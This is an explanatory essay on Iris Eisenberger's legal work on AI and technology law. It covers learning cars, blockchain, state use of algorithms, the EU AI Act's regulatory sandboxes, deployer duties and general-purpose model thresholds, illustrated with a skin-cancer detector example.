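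The same opacity makes it harder to assign responsibility. After a crash, investigators may be able to establish the circumstances but not why the car reacted wrongly; the cause could be a mistake in the training data. For minor offences, Gruber and Eisenberger ask whether the authorities should fine the keeper, the passengers or the manufacturer. For serious ones, they suggest taking the cars off the road until an update corrects the fault. This doesn't work if each car keeps learning by itself, because the cars then no longer share a version that the manufacturer could correct.

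The authors warn that justification, responsibility and attribution could lose their central place in the legal system. Other contributors to the book are less alarmed. Maximilian Harnoncourt, writing on civil liability, expects fault to matter less and strict liability to matter more, with manufacturers bearing more of the cost. Strict liability doesn't require proof of fault, so victims could receive compensation even if nobody can explain the network's decision. The warning applies better to criminal law, which needs a person to blame. Karin Bruckmüller and Stefan Schumann consider whether that could be a driver who fails to intervene or a manufacturer who programs badly.

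Eisenberger's limits on dilemma algorithms are harder to enforce when cars learn. An inspector has to stage many scenarios and watch for a pattern, because there is no way to look up whether a network spares the larger group or people who look wealthy. She and Gruber therefore want rules on what the networks are trained to do, who trains them and what data they use. They want society to debate these rules before such cars become common, since by then other people may have had to adapt to them. For example, the law might forbid pedestrians to cross until a car has stopped, or require them to give a hand signal that the car can recognise.

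Austrian law was far from such a system when the book appeared in 2017, since it allowed automated vehicles on public roads only for tests. Kirchmair notes that in August 2022 the EU added common procedures for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Lachmayer thought the Austrian test rules violated the legality principle. They lacked definitions, and in his view the legislature had reacted by reflex with isolated provisions, so neither applicants nor other road users could tell clearly what the law permitted.

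### When code takes over from law

Eisenberger wrote about algorithmic personalisation, the automatic tailoring of online content to individual users, as early as 2011. In her 2017 article on blockchain, she examines what happens to self-determination when software performs the functions of law.

Lawyers usually tell this history as one of loss. In the late 1960s, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state would violate human dignity by compulsorily registering and cataloguing the whole person. The court still allowed the survey at issue, which asked about holidays. In its 1983 census ruling, it recognised a right to informational self-determination, which means that individuals may in principle decide who learns and uses their personal data.

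Eisenberger presents blockchain as the opposite case. A blockchain is a database of which every computer in a network keeps a full copy. The network adds new transactions like links in a chain, and nobody can alter the record without changing all the copies. Facebook and Google centrally control the flow of information on their services, whereas all the participants in a network such as Bitcoin manage it together under pseudonyms. Outsiders can hardly trace what they do, so they have a protected space that neither a company nor the state can easily supervise.

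But this freedom has limits. In theory anyone can take part in Bitcoin mining, the computing work behind the currency, but its high cost favours a few large participants. Everyone also has to act within the code. Eisenberger compares code to a speed bump, which forces drivers to brake whether or not they accept the rule. Only people with special knowledge can get round the code.

Cryptocurrency programmers set binding standards without an election or democratic control. Bitcoin's inventor is known only by a pseudonym, and the explicit aim of many cryptocurrencies is a financial system outside state control. Legal regulation depends on having someone to hold responsible, and such a person is hard to find. Most participants become visible only when they exchange their bitcoins for euros, and those whom the state can identify rarely have any influence over the system. The programmers are often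 unknown or out of reach. Treating the system itself as a legal person would conflict with the traditional idea that people make law for people.

Eisenberger concludes that we should ask who is making the decisions and how the public can hold them to account. She thinks it is a mistake to ask whether digitalisation brings more or less self-determination. She wants new checks on power to prevent a possible "techno-dictatorship", and she wants programmers to be more aware of their power.

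This analysis fits Bitcoin much better than digitalisation in general. A legislature can regulate Facebook's owner, and even with Bitcoin the state can intervene when it is exchanged into euros. Her speed bump example also shows that technical control can serve the law, since a public authority usually decides where to put one. The Austrian Constitutional Court's ruling on speed measurement, which required deletion by design, rests on the same idea. The democratic problem arises when the people who build the technical barrier are not accountable to anyone.

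She has returned to the theme in lectures. In the title of a 2016 talk, she asked whether blockchain erodes the state in favour of technical efficiency, according to the University of Vienna's *List of Lectures and Organised Events*. She used the word "erosion" again in her 2024 inaugural lecture.

### The state as a user of AI

In the blockchain article, Eisenberger warns that the space for self-determination will shrink further if the state, too, increasingly relies on mass data analysis and algorithmic decisions. She spoke on AI and fundamental rights at the Austrian Jurists' Conference in June 2022. Her 15-page paper, *Grundrechtliche Herausforderungen durch den Einsatz von KI* (Eisenberger 2024), sets out both well-known and new problems and ends with the concept of a "liberal breadline". The University of Vienna's *New publication by Iris Eisenberger* calls the concept particularly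 important today but does not define it.

In 2020 Eisenberger and Tina Ehrke-Rabel spoke about automated administrative procedures at federal level, and in 2025 Eisenberger spoke about AI in public administration at a conference of the Austrian pension insurance authority. She gave several talks on statistical models during the Covid-19 pandemic, including one on the fundamental-rights duties involved in such modelling. Between 2020 and 2023 she presented the legal side of Responsible Robotics, a project on how AI changes work and knowledge in health care.

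The problems of the learning car would also arise in a public authority. If a pension authority trained a network on its past decisions and let it reject applications, mistakes and prejudices in the old files would carry over into the new decisions, much as a learning car can pick up bad driving. The authority would be in a worse position than the carmaker, because the legality principle requires it to decide on the basis of statute, and the network would have drawn its criteria from the files. A rejected applicant would also need to know the reasons in order to appeal.

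Authorities use pandemic models to justify general rules, such as closing schools, rather than to decide individual cases. The forecasts depend on what the modellers choose to assume about how people will behave. Courts can review whether a restriction is proportionate only if the authority discloses these assumptions and explains why it relied on them.

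## The EU AI Act, regulatory sandboxes and general-purpose models

EU law now covers much of what Eisenberger wanted parliaments to settle about learning machines. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, which either belong to products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I), or serve listed purposes such as recruitment and welfare benefits (Annex III). Chatbot providers must make sure that users know they are dealing with AI, and general-purpose models have separate rules. According to a paper published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the bans and the duties for general-purpose models already apply. The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them,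 to December 2027 at the latest for the listed purposes and August 2028 for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", then amended the Act in 2026. Under the Commission's proposed timetable, neither set of high-risk rules applies yet in December 2026.

In *Regulating AI*, a guest article for her university's magazine, Eisenberger (2024) describes the Act as classical product safety law that regulates "too much and too little at the same time". She writes that it gives companies expensive and difficult tasks but offers little or no protection against military AI or the technology's effects on the climate. She still thinks the Act is much better than its reputation. She also asks who is allowed to experiment, a question she had already worked on in a paper about the Act's regulatory sandboxes.

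### A skin-cancer detector in the sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Financial regulators made the idea popular. Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger (2023) examined the draft Act's version in *Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act*. They asked how useful it would be for testing an AI system that detects skin cancer, and whether it could reconcile innovation with safety. They saw considerable potential, but also five legal problems.

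Such a test can put patients at risk. Suppose a start-up's software finds 90 per cent of melanomas and wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless moles. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a melanoma, it misses 2 cancers and flags 196 healthy people for further examination. The start-up can't know whether the software performs this well in a clinic until it tries it there, but if the doctors rely on it, two patients may go home with an untreated cancer.

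Under the adopted Act, the start-up would apply to a national authority, which has three months to decide. The two then agree on a sandbox plan. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* cites the Act's definition of this plan as a document that sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements of the work.

During development, the authority advises the start-up and watches for risks. It can suspend the project if there is no effective way to reduce them. Article 59 lets developers of certain public-interest systems, including those for detecting disease, train them on personal data collected for another purpose, such as a hospital's old photographs of moles. They may do so only if anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. They must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete it afterwards, and the work must not lead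 to decisions about the people in the photographs.

The start-up can then test the software on patients inside the sandbox if it and the authority agree on safeguards. In the more cautious design, a dermatologist examines each patient without seeing the software's result. This design measures the error rate but not how doctors behave once they trust the software, so the start-up will eventually want a test in which the result influences treatment.

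At the end, the authority writes an exit report. The bodies that later assess the detector must take the report into account favourably, but the detector still has to go through the normal assessment procedure for medical devices before anyone can sell it.

### Five objections

Buocz and colleagues object that the Commission's 2021 draft blurred the boundary between EU and member state powers. National authorities were to run the sandboxes, while the Commission was to set the admission criteria and the participants' rights and duties in implementing acts, detailed rules that it issues without a vote in Parliament. National medical device authorities and ethics committees would have remained responsible for studies on patients. A start-up that received conflicting instructions from these bodies would not have known which to follow.

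They also raise concerns about legality. The draft left unclear which rules, if any, an authority could relax and when it had to admit an applicant. Such gaps are hard to reconcile with Austria's legality principle.

Sandboxes raise a problem of equal treatment because a company admitted to one gets the regulator's advice and its competitor does not. The draft gave small providers priority but otherwise left the selection criteria open. Patients are also in unequal positions, since only those at the test clinic bear the risk of the test.

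Innovators who took part in a sandbox remained liable for damage to third parties, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act did not protect them against fines either. A start-up that followed the authority's advice exactly could still have to pay damages for a missed melanoma.

The most serious objection from the patients' side is that the draft did not require their informed consent. The adopted text answers these objections to differing degrees:

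| Objection to the draft | Articles 57 to 61 as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred EU and national powers | Each member state must set up or join a sandbox; the Commission lays down common rules | Partly met |
| Legality | The Act defines the sandbox plan, the aims and the power to suspend tests, but leaves authorities wide discretion | Partly met |
| Equal treatment | Anyone who meets transparent and fair criteria may take part; access is generally free for small firms | Partly met |
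| Liability risk | No fines under the Act for participants who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith; liability for damage remains | Partly met |
| No required consent | Article 61 requires consent only for tests outside sandboxes | Unmet |

Soon after the Act's adoption, *The EU passes the AI Act* pointed out that much of the detail was left to individual member states. The division of powers has since become more complicated. After the 2026 amendment, *Art. 57* of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission's AI Office run its own sandbox at EU level. This is mainly for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, so a start-up with a skin-cancer detector would normally still deal with a national authority.

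Legislators improved the position on liability but made the treatment of providers less equal. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites the protection from fines as evidence that the Act supports innovation, but a competitor outside the sandbox can be fined for the same mistake. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) notes that providers remain liable during supervised real-world testing. This rule is unwelcome to start-ups but better for a patient whose melanoma is missed, who would otherwise bear the loss from someone else's experiment. The objection about liability is therefore weaker than the one about consent.

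Buocz and colleagues propose a more targeted legal basis modelled on conventional testing procedures, such as clinical investigations of medical devices. The sponsor of a clinical investigation submits a plan to the national authority and an ethics committee. The law sets the conditions for the study, requires informed consent and obliges member states to have a system for compensating injured participants. Anyone who meets the conditions can run a study, so the authority does not have to choose between applicants. This model addresses most of the five objections.

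The recommended procedure is also demanding, and some companies want a sandbox because they hope for something lighter. The procedure already exists for skin-cancer detectors. The proposal would change more for systems with no tradition of using it, such as software that ranks job applicants. A wrong result from such software does not injure anyone physically, and a full clinical procedure could be excessive.

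### Do the consent rules reach a medical device?

Under Article 61, people must freely consent before they take part in a test. The provider must first explain the test's purpose and duration, their rights, and how to ask for the system's prediction or decision to be reversed or disregarded. The consent must be dated and documented, and the participant must receive a copy, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

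Article 60's title refers to testing outside sandboxes. Article 76 partly closes the gap by requiring authorities to check compliance with Article 60, including its consent condition, when they supervise real-world testing inside a sandbox. But in the 2024 wording, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 60*, the article covered only the purposes listed in Annex III. A skin-cancer detector is high-risk because it is a medical device, which puts it in Annex I. The new consent rule therefore did not cover the example Buocz and colleagues had used to show that such a rule was needed.

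Patients still had some protection, because Article 60 did not affect other law on testing such products and the Medical Device Regulation requires informed consent for clinical investigations. The gap mattered more for products such as toys and machinery, whose safety laws have no comparable procedure for tests on people.

Since the amendment, Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which governs real-world testing, also covers products listed in Section A of Annex I, where the 2024 Act put medical devices, toys and machinery. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, Article 60a allows real-world tests only if a member state chooses to permit them and adopts a framework.

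The Commission's proposed reform of medical device law would move medical devices from Section A to Section B, where most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed parliamentary amendments that would also have taken medical AI out of the core high-risk rules. The group argued that protection would then depend on later legal acts and standards, whose timing and coverage were not guaranteed. If the reform passes, patients' consent in a skin-cancer test will again depend mainly on medical device law.

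### Sandboxes in practice

The original Act required every member state to have a working sandbox by 2 August 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, 2026). Spain had launched one for high-risk systems by 2025. Germany first simulated a sandbox in a pilot project with two medical AI products (Bundesnetzagentur, *AI regulatory sandboxes*). A ministry draft of September 2025 would put the Bundesnetzagentur, the telecommunications and energy regulator, in charge of the German sandboxes (ZEVEDI, 2026). Austria had no national AI sandbox when Strahberger and Sesztak surveyed its law in *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025). A reliable count for all 27 countries is hard to find, and it would depend on what counts as a working sandbox, because some schemes elsewhere offer only legal advice and never test a product.

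The evidence in favour of sandboxes comes largely from finance. The European Parliamentary Research Service cites a World Bank report on financial technology that confirms benefits of sandboxes but warns that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh them. Results from finance apply only partly to other fields, since a regulator can order a bank to repay a customer but cannot undo a late cancer diagnosis.

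*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) names three challenges: the authorities' capacity, coordination between them, and the scheme's attractiveness to providers. Attracting providers is difficult because a company must disclose its product to a regulator and spend time on the sandbox plan, for limited benefits. It gets advice, protection from fines under the Act and a favourable report, but no exemption from the high-risk requirements and no presumption that its product complies.

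*Guiding AI in radiology*, the European Society of Radiology's recommendations of February 2025, argues that national sandboxes are not enough for medical AI, because a proper test needs data from several countries, many types of equipment and a diverse group of patients. In the skin-cancer example, a detector that finds 18 of the 20 melanomas in a test on 1,000 people could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere between 68 and 99 per cent. A single clinic may also see too few patients with dark skin to show whether the software works for them. Member states can set up joint sandboxes, which would provide more patients but again raise the question of which authority is in charge.

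The reform of medical device law would add another kind of sandbox. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* criticises the proposal for not clarifying how this sandbox would relate to those under the AI Act or to national rules on clinical research. A start-up might then have to choose between two schemes with different supervisors, which is close to the confusion of powers that Buocz and colleagues warned of in 2023.

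### When a whole district is the test site

The sandbox paper builds on work from SCALINGS, an EU research project, and is part of Thomas Buocz's dissertation, according to the University of Vienna's *Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act* (2023). Eisenberger had earlier worked with Sebastian Pfotenhauer, an innovation researcher at the Technical University of Munich, on living labs, which are places such as city districts where researchers and companies try out new technology in everyday surroundings. In September 2019 the two gave a talk in New Orleans called "Living in the Laboratory – Opting In and Opting Out in Test Bed Scenarios", according to the University of Vienna. In the title of a talk in Washington that February, Eisenberger had asked whether life in such a laboratory leads "towards experimental citizenship". Neither talk seems to have become an article.

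Consent is harder to obtain in a living lab than in a clinic. A patient can decline the skin-cancer test and see a dermatologist instead, but someone who lives in a district where experimental vehicles are being tested can opt out only by staying off the street. If the law required everyone's consent, a single resident could stop the trial. A vote by the local council would give the trial democratic approval, but it would not help a resident who objects.

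### Providers, deployers and fundamental rights

Eisenberger's most detailed work on the adopted Act is in legal commentaries, which explain a statute article by article for courts and practitioners. She annotates Articles 16 to 21, 26 and 27 in the German commentary edited by Martini and Wendehorst (2024). In the second edition, published in December 2025, she shares the work with T. S. Zhegu-Binder, and the section on Articles 26 and 27 has grown from 29 to 54 pages, according to page ranges listed by the University of Vienna. The university's *List of Publications of Team Forgó and Team Eisenberger* also includes her annotations with Thomas Binder in a 2024 English commentary. These cover the reuse of personal data in sandboxes (Article 59), real-world testing (Article 60) and support for small companies (Article 62).

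Articles 16 to 21 concern providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed. A provider must run a quality management system, keep the technical documentation for ten years, store the system's automatic logs, correct faults and cooperate with the authorities. Under Article 26, deployers, such as hospitals or employers that use the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

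Article 27 comes closest to Eisenberger's constitutional interests. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain banks and insurers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If a pension authority wanted software to help decide on benefits, it would have to describe how it would use the software and how often, whom the software could affect and harm, and who would oversee it. It would also have to plan what to do if something went wrong, including how people could complain. It would then have to notify the supervisory authority of the result, but it would not need approval. The Act does not expressly require it to abandon the project if the risks are serious.

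In *Regulating AI*, Eisenberger argues that the Act leaves the protection of fundamental rights mainly to industry and to the administrative bodies that use AI. Article 27 supports her argument, since the pension authority assesses its own plans and citizens have no part in the procedure. She adds that the Act does not empower individuals. They can report violations, and people affected by certain AI decisions have a right to an explanation, but she considers these late additions only marginally related to the traditional protection of fundamental rights.

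Eisenberger's statement that violations of fundamental rights "are not enforceable" is true of the Act alone, but too strong for the law as a whole. A pensioner whom the authority wrongly rejects can still appeal under ordinary administrative law and rely on constitutional rights. Job applicants can sue under equality and data protection law. She herself stresses in the article that there was no shortage of law before the Act, only a reluctance to apply it. The Act could have added an easier way to prove a violation, and its duties to keep logs and documentation may help with that if courts let claimants see the records.

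### General-purpose models

Eisenberger's clearest published statement on general-purpose models is the opening of *Regulating AI*, where she asks why a Viennese sausage stand has to meet more requirements than a "socio-technological experiment worth billions". In April 2024, when she wrote this, companies could put a language model on the market without any outside quality check, even if millions of people used it within weeks.

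The Act has only partly changed this. Every provider of a general-purpose model must now have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and stress-test them, reduce serious risks and protect them against theft and attack. Eisenberger's short summary does not clearly separate these two levels, and readers could think the copyright duty applies only to the most powerful models. As *Navigating the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act for Healthcare* outlines, the AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. But no authority has to approve a model before its release, so the comparison with the sausage stand still partly holds.

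Eisenberger complains that the rules for deciding which models carry systemic risk are barely comprehensible. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable settings) by the number of text fragments in the training data and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 6 × 10^24 calculations to train on 10 trillion fragments, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion, which is above it. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

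The threshold is easier to apply than her complaint suggests, but it measures the effort that went into a model rather than the harm the model can do. The EU's definition of nanomaterials has a similar weakness, since it is based on counting particles and doesn't show whether they are dangerous. In both cases the threshold is simple enough that companies can tell whether the rules apply to them, and the legislature relies on experts to correct it when it no longer fits.

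Eisenberger lectured on general-purpose models in Taiwan in March 2025, but she does not annotate the chapter on them in the German commentary. Her earlier talks on language models and democracy include "Large Language Models: Experimenting with Democracy", given in Paris in November 2023 at a workshop for contributors to a planned handbook on living labs, and "Human Rights, AI Models, and the Quest for Pluralism", given in Zurich in March 2024. Published versions of these talks are hard to find, as is one of her December 2023 keynote in Aarhus, "EU AI Act: Overreach, Underreach, No Reach". The first two terms in the keynote's title match the later published judgement that the Act regulates too much and too little. She also used that contrast, as a question, in the title of a four-page chapter for an Austrian ministry's 2024 volume on AI.

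Eisenberger has published only briefly on pluralism. At the end of *Regulating AI*, she warns of a world of AI-based classification in which people gradually turn from subjects with fundamental rights into objects controlled by technology. She contrasts this with a liberal democracy whose freedoms let people develop and be different. The warning applies most directly to systems that sort people, such as those that select job applicants or predict crime. A language model that millions of people consult could also make their opinions more alike without classifying anyone, and the duties in the Act's high-risk chapter are poorly suited to that danger.
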